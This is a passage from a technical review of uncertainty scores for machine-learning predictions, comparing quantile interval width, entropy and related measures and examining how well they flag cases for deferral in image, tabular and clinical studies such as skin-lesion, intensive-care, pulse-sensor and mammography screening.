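Gustafsson and colleagues had found similar failures in images. They tested 90% intervals from ten methods on eight datasets. Five of the methods always answer, and five can abstain. They used conformal prediction to calibrate all the intervals on validation images from the training conditions. On two comparison datasets without shift, the quantile regression intervals covered 90% and 91% of outcomes. The table gives coverage under shift, in per cent, for three of the methods that always answer. The Gaussian ensemble combines five networks that each predict a mean and a variance.

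| Task | Change in test images | Quantile regression | Constant-width conformal | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells (synthetic) | Counts outside the training range | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | Angles missing from training | 70 | 66 | 73 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| Heart volume from ultrasound | Relaxed instead of contracted hearts | 71 | 60 | 80 |
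| Brain tumour size | Other scans from the same collection | 88 | 89 | 87 |
| Skin lesion size | Australia instead of Austria | 72 | 71 | 82 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Other hospitals | 68 | 84 | 55 |
| Area of buildings from the air | Rural Austria instead of US cities | 76 | 64 | 81 |

Quantile regression, which lets interval width vary, had higher coverage than constant-width intervals on four datasets and lower coverage on the other four. In the cell-counting task, training images contained 50 to 150 cells and test images contained 1 to 200. If the test counts were evenly spread and coverage stayed at 90% within the training range, the intervals contained only about 14% of the counts outside that range.

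### Ensembles of quantile regressors

One way to estimate model uncertainty as well is to train several quantile models on different subsamples of the data and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (Ansari, Seidel and Babaei, 2025) does this with neural networks and uses the predicted quantiles to estimate data uncertainty.

Noise and model uncertainty are hard to estimate separately where data are scarce. Each network may fit the noise in its own subsample, so noise looks like model uncertainty. The quantiles can also become arbitrary, so missing data look like noise. This second error occurred when Ansari and colleagues simulated a noise-free robot arm and left part of one joint's range of movement out of the training data.

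The proposed remedy is to collect new data wherever either estimate is high, retrain, and repeat. Any uncertainty that disappears was model uncertainty, and the rest is noise. The robot-arm example took four rounds to resolve. The procedure requires repeated training and a way to obtain outcomes for chosen inputs, which a simulator provides but a hospital often cannot. The tests covered only this simulation and an artificial function, and did not measure how well the scores identify errors.

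Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one interval. On each side of the central prediction, the margin is

γ₁ × quantile margin + γ₂ × ensemble margin

The ensemble margin comes from refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the training data. Validation data determine both multipliers. Because the ensemble margin varies between inputs, this method can change how inputs rank by interval width.

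In simulations, quantile intervals covered too few outcomes where data were sparse, while intervals from the ensemble alone became too wide there. Intervals that combined the two methods stayed close to the target coverage in both sparse and dense regions. On 17 real datasets, with all intervals adjusted to equal coverage, ordinary quantile intervals were on average 28.3% wider than the combined intervals, and ensemble intervals were 17.5% wider.

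Azizi and colleagues also fit their quantiles to the errors of a central prediction instead of to the outcomes themselves, and much of the gain over quantile regression seems to come from this change. Quantile intervals fitted this way were only 3% wider than the combined ones. The real datasets were also split at random, so they do not show how the multipliers would perform in new conditions. Lawal and colleagues' tuning results give reason to doubt that they would perform well, since settings chosen on familiar data gave no reliable benefit under hard shift.

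### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz use a separate score to detect unfamiliar inputs. They train functions called certificates to output zero on familiar data, and the score is the sum of the squared certificate outputs. The certificates must have unit length and be at right angles to one another, because a function that is zero everywhere would be useless. With squared-error training, the certificates correspond to the directions in which the training features vary least.

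Suppose a network has two features, and the second is always twice the first in the training data. The certificate is (2 × first − second)/√5, which is zero for all training inputs, and the score is its square. An input with features 3 and 1 has a score of 5 and looks unfamiliar. An input with features 300 and 600 has a score of 0, however far it is from the training data. Certificates can therefore miss extreme inputs that keep the usual relations between features, which is a common form of extrapolation.

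In the tests on image classifiers, removing the right-angle requirement lowered the average AUROC for unseen classes from 0.90 to 0.86. Distance to the nearest training images scored 0.68. These results may not carry over to regressors, because Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz recommend training certificates with the loss used for the main task, and principal component analysis, which is closely related to certificates trained with squared error, averaged 0.59. Certificates take little compute to add, since they form a single extra layer and the original network does not have to be retrained.

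### Distance and density in feature space

Gustafsson and colleagues tested two other scores for detecting unfamiliar images. For the first, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's 512 features and rejected images in regions of low density. For the second, they rejected images whose ten nearest training images were too far away. They set both thresholds to reject 5% of the validation images, and combined the scores with a Gaussian model instead of quantile regression.

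The density score worked well in the synthetic cell-counting task, where it raised coverage from 54% to 89%, although the model answered only 54% of the images. On heart ultrasound images, it raised coverage only from 73% to 75%, with 71% of the images answered. On aerial images, it raised coverage from 70% to 77%, with 65% answered. The distance score lowered coverage on the aerial images to 65%, with 84% answered, so it tended to reject images whose intervals contained the true value. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better models of density, but they do not explain why the synthetic results were different.

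Distance from the training data can also be used to widen intervals instead of rejecting inputs. The method of Cabezas and colleagues draws many plausible versions of a quantile network and builds an interval from their lower and upper ends. It discards fewer of the extreme ends when the nearest training cases are far away, then applies the usual conformal correction. In predictions of concrete strength, the ratio of interval width for outliers to that for typical inputs was 1.15 with this method and 0.83 with conformalised quantile regression.

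Most of that increase did not come from the distance rule, because a version without it already had a ratio of 1.09. Adding the rule still improved a combined score for width and misses on all 12 datasets. However, the method must draw and evaluate many networks, and its intervals are not always better. On power-plant output, its combined score was 17.7, against 15.3 for conformalised quantile regression (lower is better). The outliers came from random splits, so this was an easier test than a real change of conditions.

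### When abstaining is the right response

Lawal and colleagues argue that abstaining is appropriate when the held-out data contain nothing like the new cases. No method can guarantee coverage from those data alone, since outcomes in the new region could follow any pattern. A finite interval there depends on how the model extrapolates, and the yacht results show that this can fail badly.

An infinite interval reflects a lack of evidence, not necessarily a large error. On the power-plant data, typical errors grew only 1.4-fold under hard shift, but the weighted method abstained on 95% of cases. On the yacht data, typical errors grew 70-fold and the method abstained on every case. Small samples can also cause abstention without shift, as they did for 31% of the yacht cases. Rejecting so many usable predictions could overwhelm the people who have to check them.

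An answer from the weighted method also does not mean that a case is safe. Under hard shift, the method answered about eight concrete cases per repetition, and its intervals covered only 67% of them. The true weights for these cases are infinite, so the estimated weights must have been much too low. The method also cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes when the inputs look familiar. Its coverage was good on the engine and carbon monoxide data, but the coverage guarantee did not apply to either.

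The case for abstaining is therefore strong if an engineer can take a measurement or use a conservative safety margin, and weaker if there is no safe alternative to acting on the prediction. Lawal and colleagues also recommend using knowledge from outside the data, such as a physical law that resistance rises with speed, or collecting a few labelled cases in the new conditions. Those cases can reveal failures that input-based checks miss. Across methods and datasets, the growth in prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage, so unusually large errors on the first labelled cases suggest that the intervals have become unreliable.

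## Quantile scores for classifiers and entropy for regressors

Quantile scores can also be used for classifiers and entropy for regressors, so the two measures can be compared on the same task. With two classes and perfect training, a quantile score ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. For regressors, entropy and interval width agree when the predicted distributions are bell-shaped but can disagree widely when a distribution has several peaks.

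### Quantiles of a hidden response

Quantiles give little information about a label that is either 0 or 1. If 70% of patients with certain features have a disease, every quantile above the 30% level is 1 and the rest are 0. *Estimation and Applications of Quantiles in Deep Binary Classification* (Tambwekar, Maiya and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that each label comes from a continuous hidden response z and is 1 when z is at least 0. For a disease, z might be its severity relative to the cut-off for diagnosis. A neural network estimates the quantiles of z, although its training data contain labels rather than values of z.

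This requires a formula that connects a quantile of z to the probability of label 1. For each level τ, Tambwekar and colleagues assume that z equals the network's output f plus noise from an asymmetric Laplace distribution. The density of this noise at e is τ(1 − τ) exp(−pinball loss of e), and a share τ of the noise is below zero, so f is the τ quantile of z. The probability of label 1 is then

p = 1 − τ exp(−(1 − τ)f) if f > 0, and (1 − τ) exp(τf) if f ≤ 0

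The training loss, binary quantile regression loss, is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label. With τ = 0.5 and f = 2, p is 0.82, and the loss is 0.29 bits if the label is 1 and 2.44 bits if it is 0. The network has one output for each quantile level, and training adds a penalty when quantiles cross.

### The confidence score δ

The classifier predicts 1 if the median of z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Its confidence score δ is the smallest d for which

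Q(0.5 − d) ≤ 0 ≤ Q(0.5 + d)

where Q(τ) is the estimated τ quantile of z. If the 20% quantile is exactly 0 and the median is positive, δ is 0.3.

Tambwekar and colleagues prove that, if the quantiles are correct, inputs with score δ have an error rate of 0.5 − δ. If the median of z is positive, the prediction is 1. Half of the distribution lies below the median. A share δ lies between 0 and the median, so the remaining 0.5 − δ lies below 0, where the prediction is wrong.

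They tested the score on 12 standard two-class data sets. The table shows the error rate (%) at each value of δ for five of them.

| Data set | δ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cases with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from the theorem | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Heart disease | 46 | 36 | 23 | 12 | 4 | 58% |
| Diabetes | 45 | 37 | 30 | 16 | 4 | 37% |
| Breast cancer | 36 | 28 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 91% |
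| Pneumonia X-rays | 72 | 31 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 92% |
| Survival after surgery | 43 | 39 | 36 | 19 | 12 | 26% |

Errors become rarer as δ rises, but most rates are higher than the theorem implies. Rounding probably explains much of the excess. By definition, scores are rounded up to a multiple of 0.1, so a reported 0.5 can stand for any value between 0.4 and 0.5, with an error rate of up to 10%. A clinic should not treat δ = 0.5 as certainty. Among 1,000 pneumonia X-rays, about 920 would have this score and about 37 of those would be misclassified, and no threshold on the reported score could separate them from the rest.

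Tambwekar and colleagues also made two-class tasks by applying cut-offs to measured quantities such as concrete strength. The theorem's line fitted the observed error rates with an R² between 0.54 and 0.99 on 16 of 18 tasks. It fitted badly on the two yacht tasks, where the classifier made far fewer errors than its scores implied.

They compared δ with Trustscore, which measures how close an input is to training examples considered trustworthy. When they sorted each data set into ten groups by Trustscore, average δ rose from 0.23 in the lowest group to 0.48 in the highest for diabetes, and from 0.35 to 0.49 for heart disease. δ is easier to interpret on its own than Trustscore. For forged banknotes, which are easy to classify, average δ was at least 0.49 in every group, while average Trustscore rose from 3.7 to 179 billion.

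The comparison shows that the two scores broadly agree on which cases are hard, but it doesn't show which score is better at finding errors. It also leaves out entropy and maximum probability, the obvious alternatives for a two-class network.

### Why δ adds no information in theory

The formula for p implies that δ and entropy should rank inputs identically. The formula gives p = 1 − τ at f = 0, and p rises with f, so the quantile Q(τ) is at least 0 exactly when p is at least 1 − τ.

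With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the cross-entropy makes p equal to the true probability of label 1 at every level. The condition Q(0.5 − d) ≤ 0 then means that p is at most 0.5 + d, and Q(0.5 + d) ≥ 0 means that p is at least 0.5 − d. The smallest d that meets both conditions is

δ = |p − 0.5|

For an input with p = 0.8, the network's outputs would be:

| Level τ | Cut-off 1 − τ | Output f |
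|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 15.04 |

The outputs change sign at τ = 0.2, so δ is 0.3 and the error rate is 0.2. Deferring the inputs with the lowest δ is therefore the same as deferring those with the lowest maximum probability or the highest entropy.

The labels contain no information about the spread of the hidden response z, because multiplying every z by ten would leave them unchanged. In simulations, the estimated quantiles followed z, but Tambwekar and colleagues first had to put both on a common scale. The Laplace assumption also cannot hold at every quantile level τ, because it gives z a different noise distribution for each τ. This does not affect δ in theory, because δ depends only on the signs of the quantiles, and the true probability p determines those signs.

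Any advantage of δ must therefore come from how the network learns from limited data. The best evidence for this concerns mislabelled training data. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the quantile loss gave 92% accuracy for breast cancer and 70% for heart disease, while ordinary cross-entropy gave 84% and 65%. With correct labels, the quantile loss was slightly less accurate on both. These results are about accuracy, so they do not show that δ ranks errors better.

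The quantile loss does not prevent overconfidence either, because, like ordinary cross-entropy, it rewards ever larger outputs on the training data. All the quantiles for a training example can then have the same sign, which gives δ = 0.5, and a new input that resembles the wrong class can get the same score.

The method also handles only two classes. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest comparing each class with all the others, or using several cut-offs on z if the classes are ordered.

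### QuantProb

Challa, Saha and Dhavala (2023), in *QuantProb*, build a quantile score from a classifier that is already trained. For two classes, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's probability p of class 1 for each training example.
2. For each level τ, relabel the example 1 if p is greater than 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a second network to predict the new labels, with τ as an extra input.
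4. For a new input, run the second network at many levels and report the share at which it predicts 1.

An example with p = 0.8 gets label 1 at every level above 0.2, which is 80% of the levels. A second network that learned these labels perfectly would therefore reproduce the first network's probabilities. QuantProb can give a different result only where the second network generalises differently, for example on distorted images.

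In practice, Challa and colleagues replace the cut-offs 1 − τ with quantiles of the classifier's logits on the training data, weighted to balance positive and negative logits. A perfect second network would then output the weighted share of training logits below the new input's logit. This rank need not equal the probability of class 1, so some calibration error is likely even on ordinary images.

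Challa and colleagues tested QuantProb on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 types of distortion at five strengths. As the distortion grew, the calibration error of maximum probability rose, while QuantProb's stayed roughly constant without a loss of accuracy. They prefer a constant error to a smaller one that grows because they expect the constant error to be easier to correct. However, when they corrected QuantProb's error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to validation data, it disappeared on undistorted images but grew with distortion.

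Calibration error may also stay constant through a dangerous change, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. Suppose a classifier has 85% average confidence and 95% accuracy on clear images, and 80% confidence and 70% accuracy on distorted ones. The gap is 10 points both times, but the classifier has gone from underconfident to overconfident. Such a change would also explain why the correction failed. Reporting confidence and accuracy separately would show whether it happened.

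QuantProb's results on unfamiliar images were mixed. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was between 92.1% and 94.8% on five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 90.1% to 91.7% for maximum probability. With a network trained on house numbers, it scored lower than maximum probability on three of the five sets, with 88.9% against 93.0% on one of them. The experiments did not test how well QuantProb ranks a classifier's errors, which matters more for deferral.

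### Differential entropy

For a continuous outcome with density p(y), the counterpart of Shannon entropy is differential entropy:

h = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy

If a tumour's diameter is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w mm, the entropy is log₂ w bits. A range of 8 mm gives 3 bits, 1 mm gives 0 bits and 0.5 mm gives −1 bit. The entropy can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. It falls without limit as the range narrows, so an entropy of 0 bits does not mean that the diameter is certain.

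Entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Using centimetres instead of millimetres lowers every entropy by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. This does not change how inputs rank, but a deferral threshold would have to fall by the same amount.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has an entropy of log₂(4.13σ) bits, and its 90% interval is 3.29σ wide. Doubling σ adds 1 bit to the entropy and doubles the width, so the two scores rank normal predictions identically. The same is true of any set of predictions whose distributions differ only in location and scale.

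Calculating differential entropy requires a model that outputs a density. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses a normal distribution for this but notes that most regression models are not explicitly trained to predict a variance. If a model assumes the same variance for every input, the entropy is also the same for every input and cannot rank them by uncertainty.

Variance is the more common choice for regressors. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses entropy for discrete outcomes but calls variance the standard measure for continuous ones. Variance also splits into data and model uncertainty, much as it does for class probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg use the average of the ensemble members' variances for data uncertainty and the variance of their means for model uncertainty. If two models predict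 12 mm and 18 mm, each with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the data uncertainty is 4 mm², the model uncertainty is 9 mm², and the total is 13 mm².

### When entropy and width disagree

Suppose machine part A will fail during day 1 or day 100, and part B will fail during day 1 or day 2, with every moment in those days equally likely. Measured in days from now, A's failure time lies in [0, 1] or [99, 100], and B's lies in [0, 2].

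| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5% quantile | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| 95% quantile | 99.9 days | 1.9 days |
| Width of the 90% interval | 99.8 days | 1.8 days |

The entropies are equal because both densities are 0.5 wherever they are not zero, and −log₂ 0.5 is 1. The 98 empty days between A's two periods do not affect its entropy, just as the order of a classifier's classes does not affect the classifier's entropy.

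Entropy and interval width can both be computed from the quantile curve. The density at the τ quantile is 1 divided by the curve's slope there, so entropy is the average of the slope's logarithm over all levels. Interval width is how much the curve rises between two levels. For both parts the slope is 2 at almost every level, so the entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A's curve also jumps by 98 days at τ = 0.5, which adds 98 days to the width but does not change the entropy, because the jump happens at a single level.

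The better score depends on the decision:

- If an engineer needs a single estimate and larger errors cost more, width is right. The best estimate for B is off by half a day on average, while no estimate for A has an average error below 49.5 days.
- If every error of more than half a day is equally bad, entropy is right. The best estimate for either part is close enough half the time.
- If someone can investigate further, entropy again gives the right comparison. For either part, learning whether it will fail during day 1 narrows the answer to a single day.

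A safety-critical system usually acts on a single number from its regressor, and large errors are usually worse than small ones, so interval width is a better default than entropy for deciding when to defer. Entropy is more useful when the system can plan for each possibility separately, such as when a car ahead could pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

Calculating both scores can reveal separate peaks in a distribution. A normal distribution with a 90% interval as wide as A's, 99.8 days, would have an entropy of 7 bits. A's entropy is 1 bit, so its probability is concentrated in a small part of that interval.

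### Highest-density regions

The highest-density region is the smallest set of outcomes with a given probability, and it can consist of several pieces. For part A, a 90% region contains 0.9 days from each period, or 1.8 days in total, the same as for part B. The two parts are therefore equally uncertain by region size, as they are by entropy.

Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, propose the size of a highest density region as an uncertainty score, QUEST. Unlike differential entropy, this size cannot be negative, and a fixed region is less sensitive to the far tails. They prove that the logarithm of the size equals the entropy of the outcomes inside the region plus the relative entropy between their distribution and a uniform one. The second term is zero if the density is flat inside the region. QUEST has a local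 version, which uses one probability level, and a global version, which averages the size over all levels.

Goring and colleagues argue that variance can mismeasure uncertainty. Moving some probability from two distant peaks into the space between them can lower a distribution's variance, but they think uncertainty should rise because the distribution is closer to uniform. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict the most likely outcome. If larger errors do more harm, however, bringing the outcomes closer together makes the prediction safer, so the uncertainty measure should fall, as variance does.

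The ranking can also depend on the chosen level. Goring and colleagues compare a U-shaped distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a humped one, and the level determines which has the larger region. The humped one is slightly more uncertain by the global version (0.375 against 0.363), even though its variance is less than half as large (0.05 against 0.125).

Their main experiment used three synthetic data sets, with normal, skewed and two-peaked outcomes. Ensembles of ten networks trained on 1,000 cases and predicted the most likely outcome for 500 others. The loss was the logarithm of how many times more probable the true peak was than the predicted one. Over 20 repetitions, deferring by global QUEST gave better results than deferring by variance, differential entropy or local QUEST on all three data sets. Local QUEST was no worse than variance or entropy, and better than variance on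 the two-peaked data.

This test computed every score using the true density, which no deployed system has. Each score combined the spread of the true density with the model's distance from that density, so it partly measured the model's error directly. The loss also favours density-based measures, since it depends on how probable a prediction is rather than how far it is from the outcome.

Most of the advantage disappeared when Goring and colleagues replaced the true density with the ensemble member that best fitted the data. Global QUEST then did worse than variance and entropy on the normal and skewed data, and only slightly better on the two-peaked data. These results give little reason to replace simpler scores unless separate peaks are common. The experiment did not include quantile interval width.

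### Scores derived from loss functions

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives entropy, variance and other uncertainty measures from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. It is proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The expected penalty of the true distribution measures data uncertainty, and any excess over it measures model uncertainty, as with log loss for classifiers.

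Data uncertainty is differential entropy under the logarithmic score and variance under squared error. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it is closely related to quantile regression. Its data uncertainty is half the average distance between two random outcomes, which is 24.8 days for part A and 0.33 days for part B. Part A is therefore far more uncertain by CRPS, as it is by interval width. For the quadratic score, data uncertainty depends on the squared density.

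Fishkov and colleagues compared the four rules using ensembles of ten networks, each of which predicted a normal distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so they scored each network's prediction against outcomes drawn from all ten predicted distributions. They tested deferral on seven image data sets, with tasks such as counting dots and estimating how much of a street scene is sky. They measured deferral with a prediction rejection ratio, where lower is better, and detection of unfamiliar images with the AUROC.

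| Rule | Deferral: total | Deferral: data part | Deferral: model part | Unfamiliar: total | Unfamiliar: model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.356 | 0.339 | 0.794 | 0.825 |
| Logarithmic | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.397 | 0.802 | 0.827 |
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.356 | 0.514 | 0.800 | 0.816 |

For deferral, total uncertainty worked about equally well with all four rules, with differences smaller than the standard deviation of 0.007. One reason is that every ensemble member predicted a normal distribution. When Fishkov and colleagues approximated the ensemble by a single normal distribution, the four measures of data uncertainty ranked inputs identically, because each then depended only on σ. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about predictions with widely separated peaks, and it included no networks trained by quantile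 regression.

The choice of rule mattered more for model uncertainty. The logarithmic score measures disagreement between two members' means relative to their predicted variance, so the same disagreement counts for less on a noisy input. The benchmark evaluated deferral by squared error, which does not adjust for predicted variance. This mismatch probably explains some of the gap between 0.397 and 0.325.

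Model uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar images, but it missed many of them. The networks had learned to read four-digit numbers from mosaics of handwritten digits. With the logarithmic score, replacing the first digit with a letter gave an AUROC of 0.92, while replacing the last digit gave only 0.58. A wrong first digit can change the answer by thousands and a wrong last digit by at most nine, so the ensemble's disagreement seems to depend more on the change's effect on the number than on how unfamiliar the image is.

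## Flagging hard cases in medicine and other safety-critical uses

On clinical data, deferring the predictions with the highest entropy usually removes a large share of a classifier's errors. The evidence is weaker for rare conditions, and few clinical studies have tested whether interval width identifies the cases that should be deferred.

### Skin lesions without a clear diagnosis

Koole and colleagues ran the clearest test on ambiguous inputs, a skin-lesion study in which average entropy was higher on indeterminate lesions than on ordinary test images. The table shows the increase for classifiers that separated malignant from non-malignant lesions. DUQ is a single network that scores an image by its distance from a typical example of each class.

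| Method | Ordinary images | Indeterminate lesions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.160 | 0.392 | 2.5 |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 0.233 | 3.3 |
| DropConnect | 0.039 | 0.144 | 3.7 |
| Flipout | 0.255 | 0.420 | 1.6 |
| DUQ | 0.134 | 0.337 | 2.5 |

Entropy varied so much between methods that a threshold chosen for one would not suit another. DropConnect's average entropy for indeterminate lesions was lower than the deep ensemble's for ordinary images. The averages also do not show how much the two groups overlap, or therefore what share of indeterminate lesions a threshold would catch.

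The methods largely agreed on which images were difficult. The rank correlation between two methods' entropies ranged from 0.54, for DropConnect and Flipout, to 0.91, for DUQ and the deep ensemble. Koole and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mostly on the image rather than the method, although the shared network design and training data probably increased the agreement. DUQ ranks the images in nearly the same order as the ensemble and needs one network instead of five, but it made more errors (9.1% against 7.4%).

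Almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy showed a measurement marker that a clinician had added. The classifiers seem to have learned to associate markers with harmless lesions, although clinicians measure lesions that they consider worth watching. The classifiers might therefore confidently label a melanoma with a marker as non-malignant. Koole and colleagues noticed this pattern by eye and did not measure how often it led to errors.

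The test set also had practically no malignant lesions on the darkest of six skin types, and only three to six on each of the next two. Entropy was lower on darker skin, but Koole and colleagues attribute this to the lack of malignant cases, so the lower entropy is not evidence that the classifiers work well for these patients.

### Smaller tests of deferral

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested two networks on brain tumour MRI scans. Deferring the 5% of scans with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%. For one of the networks, deferring the 50 highest-entropy scans in every 1,000 would cut errors from 38 to 19. Deferring 50 scans at random would remove about two errors.

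A less accurate classifier has to defer many more cases. In *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, a model for breast cancer data had an accuracy of 79% when it answered every case. When it deferred the cases with the highest entropy, its accuracy on the rest rose to 89% with 70% of cases answered, and to 96% with 30% answered.

The same study trained a model on four of five breast cancer subtypes and tested it on the fifth. Average entropy doubled, from 0.133 to 0.271, but 0.271 is still at most a fifth of the maximum for four classes. So the model was still fairly confident about cancers for which it had no correct label.

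*MultiRetNet* grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images. Its average entropy was 0.456 on 70 correct predictions and 0.686 on 15 wrong ones. The reported test statistic implies that, if each wrong prediction is paired with each correct one, the wrong prediction had the higher entropy in 795 of the 1,050 pairs, an AUROC of 0.76. This AUROC is imprecise because there were only 15 errors.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

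Deferral by entropy can also appear to make a classifier worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient might have.

They used AUROC to measure how well the models separated patients with a condition from those without it. This AUROC is different from the one for separating errors from correct predictions. They then deferred more and more of the high-entropy predictions and summarised the AUROC across all the shares of predictions answered. If deferral works, this figure should be higher than the AUROC for all patients.

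| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MedFuse (records and X-rays) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute deferral's poor results to poor calibration among patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2% over all patients but 49% among those with the condition. Deferral worked worst for the conditions where the error among patients who had them was high.

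Both measures may exaggerate the problem, though. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a probability of 8%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but among patients who have the condition, the gap between prediction and outcome is 92 percentage points. A large gap in this group is therefore normal for a rare condition that is hard to predict.

The AUROC can also fall when deferral works as intended. If a model rarely gives a condition a probability above 50%, its highest-entropy predictions are for the patients at highest risk. Deferral sends these patients to a clinician. The remaining patients have similar, low risks, so they are harder to tell apart.

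Patients who have a rare condition but receive a low predicted probability are at risk of being missed. A probability of 2% has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the system would not refer them. Temperature scaling cannot help with two-class predictions like these. Giving rare conditions more weight in training helped MedFuse, but the gains across conditions and models were small and rarely statistically significant. Counting the missed diagnoses for each condition, at each share of cases the system answers, would be a better test of safety.

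### Heart rhythm and blood pressure from pulse sensors

QUMPHY, a European research project, studies predictions from the optical pulse sensors in smartwatches and hospital finger clips. Its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) covers one classification problem, detecting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in 25-second recordings, and one regression problem, estimating blood pressure from 10-second recordings.

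A deep ensemble for detecting atrial fibrillation had an overall calibration error of 0.074, but the error was 0.013 for recordings without the condition and 0.186 for recordings with it. Its entropies were also less reliable for recordings with the condition. As in the intensive-care study, grouping by the true class makes calibration look worse than it is.

Recalibration had a more serious drawback. QUMPHY used isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted probabilities with an increasing step function fitted to held-out data. This lowered the overall calibration error to 0.050, but accuracy on recordings with atrial fibrillation fell from 61% to 46%. The test recordings came from only 24 people, so these figures may not hold for other patients.

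QUMPHY used quantile regression for blood pressure, with and without conformal correction. The table gives the coverage of systolic pressure intervals with a stated level of 68%, for two network designs.

| Network | Test patients | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Also in the training data | 65% | 68% |
| AlexNet | New | 66% | 61% |
| ResNet | Also in the training data | 65% | 67% |
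| ResNet | New | 65% | 61% |

The correction made coverage worse for new patients. QUMPHY suggests that the held-out and test patients were too different. The 16,200 held-out recordings came from 45 people, and recordings of the same person resemble one another, so they provided far less evidence for the correction than 16,200 recordings from different people would have. Intervals with a stated level of 95% kept about 95% coverage for new patients.

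The predictions for new patients were also poor. AlexNet's average error with quantile regression was 12.5 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for predicting the median pressure from the training data for everyone. QUMPHY did not test deferral by interval width and left the choice of thresholds for rejecting predictions to future work.

### Entropy and interval width on the same patients

No published study seems to compare predictive entropy with quantile interval width on the same data. QUMPHY applied them to different tasks. Blood pressure would suit such a comparison, because doctors treat it both as a number and as a set of classes. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes: non-elevated, elevated and hypertensive. A systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more counts as hypertensive.

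The two scores could rank patients very differently. Suppose the predictions for two patients' systolic pressure are normal distributions:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 140 mmHg | 170 mmHg |
| Standard deviation | 3 mmHg | 12 mmHg |
| 90% interval | 135 to 145 mmHg | 150 to 190 mmHg |
| Interval width | 10 mmHg | 39 mmHg |
| Probability of 140 mmHg or more | 50% | 99.4% |
| Entropy of the class | 1 bit | 0.05 bits |

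A clinic that used entropy to decide whom to refer would choose patient A, while one that used interval width would choose patient B. Referring A is better if treatment starts at 140 mmHg, because B almost certainly needs treatment, but referring B is better if the dose depends on the exact pressure.

Harris and colleagues suggest that a clinician might measure again when the interval contains the treatment limit. This rule would select patient A, as entropy does.

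### A simulation of breast cancer screening

The largest of these referral tests, reported in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used 41,469 past mammography examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme. Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated a system in which AI decides alone when its uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read all other examinations. They chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

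HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* describes a test of eight uncertainty measures. The best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. With this measure, AI read 38% of the examinations alone. The system recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

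The AI distinguished cancers better on the low-entropy examinations, which it read alone, than on the others (AUROC 0.96 against 0.87). Low entropy did not mean cancer was unlikely, since the low-entropy group had 9.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the other group had 8.6. AI alone would also have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman.

The AI would have missed one cancer found by screening, an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman. It gave her examination a low cancer probability and low uncertainty. One of the two radiologists had also considered the breast normal.

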